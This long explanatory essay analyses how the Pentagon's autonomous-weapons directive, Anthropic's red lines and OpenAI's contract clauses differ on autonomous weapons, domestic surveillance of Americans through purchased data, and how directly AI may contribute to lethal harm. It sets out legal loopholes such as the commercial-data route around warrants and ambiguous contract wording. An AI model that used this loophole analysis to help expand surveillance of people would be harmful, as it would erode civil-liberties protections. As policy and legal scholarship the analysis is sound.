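On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue the new version and required annual reviews thereafter. It gave little detail on what should change, requiring only that the new version take account of rapidly evolving AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

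The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department issued the update or what a new version would change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons, which should begin work by October 2027. The article doesn't mention the directive, which neither confirms nor rules out an update. The 2023 text is still the one to compare with the companies' limits, because OpenAI's contract cites it by date.

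Expectations for the update varied widely in June. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that it could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a poorly tested system. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. A looser directive would affect the swarm most of the four cases, because it is the only one that now needs senior approval.

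### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's red line covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", as Amodei put it. He called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy. The red line allows a drone that finishes its attack on a chosen tank, and a system in which an operator approves each strike, however quickly.

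The word "entirely" makes Anthropic's category smaller than the Pentagon's. The ship's missile defence is autonomous under the directive, but a sailor can stop it, so humans are not entirely out of the loop. Launching a swarm should not count as being in the loop, because somebody launches every swarm and Anthropic's line would then forbid nothing. A more sensible reading is that a person must have some part in choosing or attacking the particular targets, and under that reading the swarm crosses the line.

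A customer could try to bring the swarm back within the limit by giving one operator a screen that shows two hundred drones and a button to recall them. Amodei's statement doesn't say how much supervision is enough, so it doesn't settle whether that operator is in the loop. Anthropic and the department would be more likely to disagree in good faith about this case than about any other.

Amodei objected mainly that today's models are unreliable, and added that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops. This reliability argument doesn't fully match the wording of the red line. A model that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier is almost as dangerous when an operator approves its proposals every three seconds as when it fires by itself. The operator helps somewhat, because they might catch an occasional mistake and there would be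 someone to hold responsible. But if unreliability is the main worry, Anthropic has good reason to worry about the fourth case too, which its red line permits.

The department's written policy is also compatible with Anthropic's position on reliability, since the directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who is actively trying to defeat the weapon. The disagreement is over who decides whether a weapon is reliable enough. The directive leaves that decision to senior officials, but under the red line Anthropic could refuse to supply a model for a weapon that had passed both reviews. The officials would know how the whole weapon performed on the test range, and Anthropic would know more about how its model tends to fail.

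### What OpenAI's clause forbids

OpenAI's public red line rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause OpenAI published is narrower. It forbids the department to let the system "independently direct" such weapons, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

The clause therefore depends on other rules for its content, and the main one, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment. The directive mentions "operator control" over the choice of targets only in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, and it doesn't require weapons to be semi-autonomous. If senior officials approved the swarm and no other law or regulation required human control over it, the clause, taken literally, would allow OpenAI's model to direct the swarm, which the public red line rules out.

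On a more generous reading, "human control" is loose shorthand for whatever human role the policy requires. The clause would then forbid using OpenAI's model in a swarm that had neither undergone its reviews nor received a waiver, or in a ship's defence system used under the exemption for supervised weapons when nobody was supervising it. Department policy already forbids both, so the clause would not make the limit any stricter. It would still be useful, because a breach of policy would also be a breach of contract and OpenAI could terminate the agreement.

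The department has sometimes described its policy as if it required human control. An official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If that were the policy, OpenAI's clause would forbid the swarm. But the directive doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop", and it explains at length how to approve weapons that select targets with no further human involvement. OpenAI could quote the official in a dispute, though the directive's text would probably carry more weight.

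The rest of the sentence in the contract forbids the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities. This part is clearer because the directive names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, so the model could not give that approval in their place.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's assurance that looser policies would not loosen the contract. The date 25 January 2023 appears in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If a new directive removed a requirement for human involvement, the department could argue that the new policy applies, and OpenAI could reply that the parties meant the old one.

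Besides citing the clause, OpenAI answers Anthropic's objection by arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself or on a device near it, and that the agreement covers only models in the cloud. This is a strong answer for the drone that has lost its link, or for a swarm in an area with heavy jamming, because a model in a distant data centre can't steer drones it can't reach. Any force that expects jamming would want its autonomous weapons to work without a connection.

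The reply is weaker for a swarm that still has its link. A model in the cloud could find the tanks in the drones' video and send back coordinates, and simple software on each drone could do the rest. CSIS argues, without mentioning OpenAI, that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover this arrangement. Its proposed definition includes any software that can select and engage targets with no further human intervention, whether it runs inside the munition or commands it from elsewhere. CSIS reasons that the lethal choice is moving from "the thing that flies" to the software that directs it. The directive's definition already depends on what a system does, so a cloud model connected to armed drones could qualify even without a revision. Cloud-only deployment therefore prevents some autonomous weapons, but OpenAI would need its classifiers and staff to stop the others.

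### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, set out its position in May 2021. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen. By this definition even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, whereas Directive 3000.09 excludes mines.

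The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, where no civilians are present and a person can supervise the weapon and shut it down in time.

The ship's missile defence could meet those conditions. The swarm might also meet them if it hunted tanks in an empty desert and an operator could recall it, but the ban would apply if its order changed from "any tank" to "any soldier". Neither company's wording makes that distinction. The directive makes it only in its exemptions, which let some weapons skip senior review if they fire at equipment and not at people.

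Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The May 2025 version of the working draft from the convention's expert group describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term many other states prefer. The phrase "identify or select" could extend the definition to the drone that lost its link, since the drone has to identify the tank again on its own before hitting it.

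The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide the next step, but the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). More than 100 states had pushed for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. The states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" some kind of instrument,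 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

The Geneva conference produced no treaty that binds the United States to human control. Such a treaty would have been a "law" that "requires human control", so the clause in OpenAI's contract would have forbidden the swarm without any change to its wording.

### The four cases compared

The table is based on the most natural reading of each wording. "Allowed" means only that the wording does not forbid the use. The laws of war still apply in every case.

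| Wording | Ship's missile defence | Drone that loses its link | Swarm with an area and a target type | Approval within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous. Allowed without senior review if supervised | Semi-autonomous. Allowed without senior review | Autonomous. Allowed after two senior reviews or with a waiver | Semi-autonomous. Allowed without senior review |
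| Anthropic's red line | Probably allowed, because a sailor can stop it | Allowed | Forbidden, but unclear if one operator can recall the swarm | Allowed |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Allowed | Allowed, but a cloud model could not guide the drone once the link fails | Allowed if the department has approved the swarm | Allowed |
| Red Cross position | Autonomous. Allowed within limits | Not autonomous | Forbidden against people. Allowed within strict limits against tanks | Not autonomous |
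| UN working draft (May 2025) | Autonomous. Allowed with judgement and control | Unclear, because the drone identifies the tank again | Autonomous. Allowed only with judgement and control | Not autonomous |

The wordings differ most on the swarm. Anthropic's line forbids it, the directive refers it to senior officials, and OpenAI's clause follows their decision. Neither "entirely" nor "requires human control" suits a developer that wants to forbid the swarm, because the first leaves room to argue about how little supervision is enough and the second makes the answer depend on the customer's policy. A ban on using the model to attack any target that an operator has not individually selected would be clearer, but it would also forbid the ship's missile defence, so the developer would need to add an exemption like the directive's.

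None of the wordings clearly forbids an operator from approving each strike within seconds. The directive comes closest, because a few seconds arguably do not allow an "appropriate" level of judgment. But the department decides what is appropriate, and it requires no senior review of such a weapon. Every definition of autonomy in the table depends on whether a person chose the target, and here one did, at least formally. A limit that covered this case would need a minimum review time, such as the sixty seconds in the repaired clause.

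## Where the line on domestic surveillance falls

Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out "mass domestic surveillance", which is not a standard term in American law. Neither company defines it in its published wording, and Anthropic hasn't used one phrase consistently. Amodei's statement of February 2026 uses "mass domestic surveillance", while Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in California, uses "surveillance of Americans en masse". The two phrases cover different people, because a French tourist in Texas is in the country but is not an American, while an American student in Paris is an American outside the country.

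### Mass, domestic, surveillance

"Mass" can refer to the amount of data collected or to the number of people examined. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque (2026) calculates in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that if only one per cent of them were Americans, the military was collecting the movements of nearly a million Americans. When an officer looks up one suspect in that data, the collection is mass but the search is not. Individual searches can also reach a mass scale without anyone running a bulk search, since a thousand analysts who each look up one different American a day would examine 365,000 people in a year.

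Whether surveillance counts as "domestic" may depend on where a person is, what nationality they hold or where the data is collected. US surveillance law mostly uses the term "U.S. person", which covers citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI's contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals", but "nationals" adds only a small group, mainly people from American Samoa. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, points out that this wording leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country legally but temporarily. OpenAI did not answer when The Atlantic raised this point for *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026).

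The word "surveillance" causes the most trouble. Most people would use it for reading through a stranger's messages and location records, however they were obtained. According to Laperruque, the US government has long maintained that only collecting data counts as surveillance, and that searching data it already holds does not. On that view, an analyst can search a database of intercepted messages for a named American without carrying out surveillance.

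### The law on collecting and buying data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search a home or tap a phone. Courts traditionally did not extend this protection to records held by a third party, such as a bank or phone company. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains how the Supreme Court has narrowed that exception. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for the government to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended the requirement to shorter periods, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

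The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates spying inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes, and it has allowed collection on a huge scale. Under a provision called Section 215, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade, until Congress restricted the programme and later ended it. Another provision, Section 702, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, along with anything Americans write to them. Officials call the collection of Americans' messages "incidental", meaning that the Americans were not the targets, even if the officials fully expected to collect their messages.

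Executive Order 12333 contains the president's general rules for the intelligence agencies and covers much of the work that FISA does not, including collection abroad. Agencies also rely on it when they buy data. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. The government holds that *Carpenter* applies only when it compels a company to produce such records, so in its view an agency can buy the same location history that it would need a warrant to demand. In March 2026 Laperruque wrote that the executive branch had never published its reasoning for this position and that no independent court had ruled on it.

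The military buys data in this market. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has received location data from phones, including some in the United States, and several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. A policy framework from the same year calls for extra protection of sensitive purchased data and lets each agency decide which data is sensitive.

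### Anthropic's argument from combining records

Anthropic's objection to an "any lawful use" clause starts from these purchases. Amodei's argument has three premises:

1. Each record is lawful to obtain. The government can buy details of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.
2. AI can join the records cheaply. Scattered facts that reveal little by themselves become a full picture of a person's life, and the process is automatic, so it works for anyone.
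3. Nobody wrote the law for this. It mainly regulates how the government obtains a record and has little to say about what happens when software combines millions of them.

If all three hold, the government could watch most of the population without breaking the law, and a contract that permits every lawful use would permit this. In a CBS interview quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, Amodei said this kind of analysis was "just never useful before the era of AI".

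Good evidence supports the first premise, though a court could still decide that *Carpenter* covers purchases. The remark about usefulness is exaggerated, because intelligence agencies were already combining location, financial and social-media data with tools such as Palantir's Gotham. According to Just Security, those tools mostly linked datasets through a shared identifier, such as a phone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can take in raw reports and posts, match an anonymous account to a named person by the style and content of the writing, and answer an open question such as who is likely to join a protest. The second premise is therefore right about labour, which used to limit how many people an agency could examine closely. AI removes much of that limit.

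The models also make mistakes. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An analyst who trusts a wrong answer may put an innocent person on a watchlist. Anthropic said in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

The third premise needs some qualification after *Chatrie*, because the Supreme Court is evidently adapting the Fourth Amendment to digital records, though so far only to those that the government compels a company to produce. Congress has known about purchases for years and hasn't banned them. The department could take that as a democratic decision to allow them, while Anthropic thinks the law has not caught up.

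Anthropic does not object to intelligence work in general, and Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that draws partly on private sources, reported that late in the talks Anthropic offered to let the department use Claude on FISA material. In return, the company would not have to support analysis of large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The department reportedly insisted on that analysis. If the account is accurate, the surveillance half of the dispute was mostly about such bulk data.

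### The department's answer

The Department of War replied that the law already forbids what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so was illegal, in a post quoted by Ford (2026) in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*. The department's chief technology officer likewise said that law and Pentagon policy made a further restriction unnecessary.

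Parnell's statement describes the law fairly if "surveillance" means intercepting Americans' calls or seizing their records without legal authority. But the department doesn't count its purchases of data as mass surveillance, so it could stand by the statement sincerely and still do what Anthropic objects to.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made a stronger claim. Asked on X about analysing commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called that false, at least by the Pentagon's own account. It cited a declassified intelligence report from 2022 that describes the Department of Defense buying such data, and a letter in which the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that Defense Intelligence Agency lawyers had approved using purchased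 location data without a warrant.

### OpenAI's clause before and after 2 March

The clause that OpenAI published on 28 February 2026 required any intelligence work with private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and several other rules. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any internal procedure is a constraint, so little monitoring would count as unconstrained. Records that a broker sells to anyone are arguably not private. The words "as consistent with these authorities" also tied the ban to rules under which agencies already buy data in bulk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told The Atlantic that the wording seemed to him to amount to "all lawful use".

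After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the department agreed on 2 March to add two sentences, though according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) they had not yet formally signed them. One states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

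The March addition addresses the biggest gap in the February clause by naming commercial data. Because it covers "use" as well as "procurement", it should also apply to data the department bought years ago. It does not contain the words "mass" or "unconstrained", so on its face it protects even a single American. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that the limit on commercial data goes beyond current law if the department applies it in good faith. His concession is more persuasive because he is a critic of the deal and co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

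The word "intentionally" worries critics because agencies describe most of their collection on Americans as incidental. The military presumably did not buy the prayer-app data to follow Americans, even if it knew the data would include them. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the wording would let the department do what it liked and then say "whoops, sorry". That is too pessimistic about some uses, because the sentence limits how the department uses the AI system. An analyst who types in an American's name does so on purpose, regardless of why the data was collected. The loophole is wider when a model processes a whole dataset without anyone singling out an American.

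"Consistent with applicable laws" can mean either that the ban fits with existing law or that it extends only as far as existing law does, in which case all lawful surveillance is still allowed. The sentence about commercial data favours the first, stricter reading. The department considers its purchases lawful, so that sentence would have almost no effect if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, and courts are reluctant to read contract terms as pointless. Still, the department could use the reference to FISA to argue for that law's narrow definition of surveillance.

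Carson set out how a determined government lawyer might get around the remaining words. The lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records is not "surveillance", because FISA uses the term for intercepting communications. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single query about who was near a certain street on a certain day would be neither. The phrase "the Department understands" is also weaker than "this prohibits". Location data usually comes without names, so the department could argue that it isn't "identifiable", although a phone that spends every night at the same house is easy to connect to a person.

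OpenAI denies that it left these openings deliberately. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that citing particular statutes does not change the agreed ban on domestic surveillance. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time for OpenAI, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes". Mulligan argued that anyone who distrusts the government's reading of a contract has no reason to trust Anthropic's contractual limits either. She is right that no wording can bind a customer who ignores it. But The Decoder counters that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions, which leave less room for convenient interpretation.

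OpenAI also says its safety stack will help enforce the red line, however lawyers interpret its wording. That depends on the model being free to refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published part of a contract document in which the department sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

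### The exclusion of the NSA

Alongside the March addition, OpenAI announced that the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use its services without a new agreement. These agencies buy a great deal of data and have the widest access to intercepted messages, so the exclusion could prevent more surveillance than the rest of the wording. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion but published no contract text for it. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained the exclusion, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on the war against Iran.

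The exclusion also applies to agencies, not to a kind of work. Laperruque asked whether NSA staff could use the model in a joint task force, or get another military unit to run a search for them. The former CIA lawyer suggested that the department could give the work to Army intelligence, with much less judicial review. Before the March addition, Mulligan had reportedly said that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that the DIA also works under Title 10, which governs military operations, and could analyse purchased data on that basis.

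OpenAI may not want the exclusion to be permanent. Mulligan wrote in March that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". The company's published account of the agreement records no later change. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the agency's key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. Testing a model is different from using it to analyse intelligence, so the NSA could take part while the exclusion stayed in force.

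### Three test cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each wording, and assumes that a unit outside the excluded intelligence agencies is using the model.

| Case | OpenAI's February clause | With the March addition | Anthropic's red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign-intelligence search returns Americans' messages | Allowed | Allowed, but a follow-up search for a named American is probably forbidden | Allowed |
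| Purchased phone-location data around a military base | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| A summary of public posts by protest organisers | Allowed | Unclear for a single summary, forbidden for a running file | Probably allowed |

**Americans in a foreign search.** An analyst asks the model to find every mention of a missile shipment in messages that the military intercepted abroad. Forty of the results turn out to come from Americans. Both of OpenAI's versions allow the search because it has a foreign-intelligence purpose and the analyst was not looking for Americans. Anthropic allows it as lawful foreign intelligence.

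The analyst then enters the name of one of the forty and asks for everything that person has written. The February clause would allow this search if the analyst followed the applicable procedures. Under the March addition, the search looks like deliberate monitoring, although the department could cite its position that searching stored data is not surveillance. Anthropic's line probably doesn't forbid it, since monitoring one person is not "mass" surveillance. If the analyst ran the same search for every American in the database, Anthropic would have good reason to object, and the department could reply that all the messages came from lawful foreign intelligence.

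Suppose someone has been flying small drones over an air base. The security office buys a month of location data for every phone within five kilometres and asks an AI model which phones stopped near the fence more than three times and where they spent the night. The purpose is legitimate, and the results may well include a spy, but the data also covers thousands of residents whose only connection to the case is that they live near the base.

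Under the February clause, the office could argue that bought data is not private and that a search limited to one area and one month is not unconstrained. The March addition forbids the search on any ordinary reading, because following phones home is tracking and the office is deliberately using commercial data to do it. Carson's hypothetical lawyer would have to argue that a single query is not tracking and that a phone without a name attached is not identifiable, even though the query finds where the phone's owner sleeps.

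Anthropic's line is less clear here. The search joins lawfully purchased records about thousands of people, which Amodei warned of, but it may count as counterintelligence, which he supports. The office could avoid much of the problem by asking only whether any phone near the fence had also been at a particular foreign embassy. The model would still process everyone's data, but the office would see only the matches.

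In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests. Suppose a unit preparing for such a deployment asks the model to summarise public posts by the twelve organisers of a march to learn its route, starting time and likely turnout. The request resembles reading a newspaper. The posts aren't private information, so the February clause doesn't cover the request, though that clause separately limits domestic law enforcement. The March addition might cover it because the unit is deliberately reading what particular Americans write. The department could answer that learning a march's route is not monitoring its organisers.

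The model could also use the same posts to keep a file on each organiser's friends, political views and daily routine, and update it every morning. That is deliberate monitoring in the ordinary sense, and the March addition should forbid it even though the posts are free to read. The addition mentions commercial data after the word "including", so the ban is not limited to purchased records.

Anthropic's line may not cover even the file, because watching twelve people is not "mass" surveillance. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups, and held records on at least 100,000 Americans. That programme would meet most definitions of "mass", but it would also have contained many small files like this one. To stop such a programme early, a developer would need to forbid building files on people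 because of their lawful political activity, however few they are and wherever the information comes from.

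## How directly AI must contribute to harm before a limit applies

An armed force can use the same language model to order spare parts and to help choose which building to bomb. Neither use involves an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the final choice of target. Most military AI falls between these two uses, and people may die because of what it produces even though it doesn't fire anything. A developer that wants to limit some of this work has to decide how directly the AI must contribute to harm before the limit applies.

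### Six uses, from the depot to the missile

| Use | Example | What must still happen before anyone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Predicting when a jet engine will need a new part | Others choose a target, plan a mission and attack |
| Translation | Putting an intercepted phone call into English | An analyst finds the call important, and others turn it into a target |
| Intelligence summary | Condensing a month of reports about a town | An officer concludes that a building there is worth attacking |
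| Target recommendation | Ranking fifty buildings by military value | An officer accepts a target, and others plan the strike |
| Strike planning | Proposing the missile, the launching unit and the time | A commander approves the plan, and a crew fires |
| Weapon release | Firing at the target | Nothing |

The rows are ordered by how many human decisions remain between the model's output and the harm. A ban on autonomous weapons applies only to part of the last row, since a weapon may steer itself to a target that a person has chosen. In the other five rows, a person still has to make a decision, so the weapon isn't autonomous, however little thought that person gives the decision.

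Decision-support systems are software that analyses data and recommends targets, strike plans or other actions to the people who formally decide. Armed forces have used them since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early systems followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues worry more about software that nominates targets than about software that processes intelligence, because the former lets people hand over the choice of who might die. They concede that both can make the same mistakes.

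Suppose a model mistranslates "wedding" as "meeting". The error can pass through the summary, the recommendation and the plan, and reach the commander as established fact. Using AI many steps before the harm gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake smaller, and it helps only if somebody checks.

One product can also do several of these jobs. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar and social-media posts, and analysts can question it in plain English. It summarises intelligence when an analyst asks what is moving through a port, but comes close to recommending a target when the analyst asks which ship matters most. A limit based on distance from harm therefore has to name tasks rather than products.

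### The Red Cross test

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published guidance in 2009 on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Civilians who do so lose their protection against attack for as long as they take part. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
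2. **Direct causation.** The act is likely to bring about the harm "in one causal step", or it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

Most hard cases depend on direct causation. A civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port contributes indirectly, while one who drives it to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part. Whether a contribution is indispensable doesn't decide the question, since supplying food is indirect even though an army can't fight without it, and a lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the other lookouts could have managed alone. An unbroken chain of events leading to the harm isn't enough either, so assembling a bomb in a workshop is indirect, while planting it is direct.

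The ICRC recognises that modern operations divide the work among many people. In a drone attack, it counts the pilot, the person marking the target, the crew collecting data and the commander as direct participants, although few of them would cause any harm alone. Its other examples of direct participation include identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces. By that measure, target recommendation and strike planning for a particular operation are as direct as weapon release. Logistics usually counts as indirect participation.

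Translations and summaries could contribute to harm directly or indirectly, depending on where they are sent. Suppose a model translates an intercepted call in which a man mentions the house where his commander sleeps. The contribution is direct if the translation goes to a unit that is about to attack the house, and indirect if it goes into an archive. The model does the same work in both cases, and a developer who can't see into the network can't tell them apart.

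The criteria fail in a different way when they are applied to the developer's own acts. Researching, designing and producing weapons are normally indirect contributions to harm, because they only build the capacity to do it. The experts the ICRC consulted generally agreed, though some had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear scientists in the Second World War, and they were divided over armed groups that build their own bombs or missiles. If even a weapons designer at an arms company contributes only indirectly, so does nearly everyone who trains a language model, however the army uses it.

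Applying the criteria to the task the model performs is more useful. But the ICRC drew the category narrowly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A broad reading would expose factory workers and many other civilians to attack, whereas an overly broad limit on AI would deprive the armed forces of a useful tool. That loss can also be serious, but it is a different kind of harm and could justify a different boundary. The criteria also don't distinguish lawful from unlawful harm. Shooting an enemy soldier meets all three, so a developer can use them to judge how close a task is to harm, but not whether the harm is wrong.

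### The UN business principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) apply to companies from the start. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote them as the UN's special representative, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them. They aren't binding law. They distinguish three kinds of connection to a human rights harm:

- A company that *causes* a harm should stop, and should help to repair the damage.
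- A company that *contributes* to a harm should end its contribution, use its leverage over the others involved to reduce what remains, and help with the repair.
- A company whose products are *directly linked* to a harm through a business relationship, without any contribution of its own, should use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm. The principles don't oblige it to repair anything.

A company without leverage should try to gain some, and if it can't, it should consider ending the relationship.

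Suppose that the man in the intercepted call was joking, that the house belongs to a family, and that the army attacks it unlawfully without checking. The developer of the translation model didn't cause the deaths, but its product is at least linked to them, and it is harder to decide whether the developer contributed. In 2017 advice on banks, the UN human rights office treated the difference between being linked to harm and contributing to it as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. A bank that learns of abuses in a project it finances and does nothing may go from being linked to the abuses to contributing to them. A developer that learned its customer was approving targets without looking at them, and carried on as before, could also go from being linked to the harm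 to contributing to it.

These grades are useful for deciding how to respond to a harm, but they don't separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Any use in the table can have a direct link to a harm, as when maintenance software keeps a bomber working and the bomber is then used in an unlawful bombing.

The principles also work only if a company can find out about a harm and influence whoever is responsible. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department of War used Claude Gov. Its main leverage was to refuse the department's terms, and when it did, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Repairing harm is equally difficult if the victims don't know which software was involved and the developer doesn't know who the victims are. The law of war also tolerates some civilian deaths, so a developer can't judge whether a strike was a violation or a lawful attack with a terrible result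 without knowing what the commander expected beforehand.

### Complicity

Philosophers of complicity ask when a person shares the blame for a wrong that someone else commits. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, even if the result would have been the same without them. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly anyone on the raid would be responsible for it.

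Kutz's view is a good answer to the excuse that a competitor would have supplied the model anyway. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If he is right, Claude wasn't necessary, but on Kutz's view being replaceable doesn't excuse either the old supplier or the new one.

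Kutz's principle is hard to apply here because the group's shared activity can be described in different ways. If the activity is national defence, which Anthropic openly supports, then Anthropic has a part in every American strike, and so does the company that makes the army's boots. If the activity is one particular attack, the developer probably has no part in it, because it didn't know the attack was happening. A developer's critics will prefer the broader description and its lawyers the narrower one, and the principle doesn't settle which is right.

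Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the dilemma of aid workers after the Rwandan genocide, who fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. In rough form, their calculation is:

> blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

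Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and on what they knew or should have known. Contribution depends partly on whether the wrong could have happened without them. The first part multiplies its factors, so a contributor who made no difference gets no blame from it, however terrible the wrong. People who wanted the wrong to happen but turned out to be no help are still blamed under the second part.

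The developer of the translation model didn't want the army to attack a family, so the second part is zero. Its contribution is substantial if no interpreter was available, but small if three were. The approach measures a developer's responsibility badly, because the developer could keep its score low by making sure it never learns how customers use its model. The words "should have known" limit this, since any company that supplies an army at war should expect some of its model's output to be used in strikes, even if it can't know which ones. The formula also has no cut-off, so two people could agree on every value and still disagree about whether to sell.

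The Red Cross criteria are the most useful for drafting a red line, provided the developer applies them to the model's task. They produce a yes-or-no answer, and the ICRC has worked through many examples. The business principles and the accounts of complicity are better suited to deciding later whether to keep a customer, once the developer has learned of a harm.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

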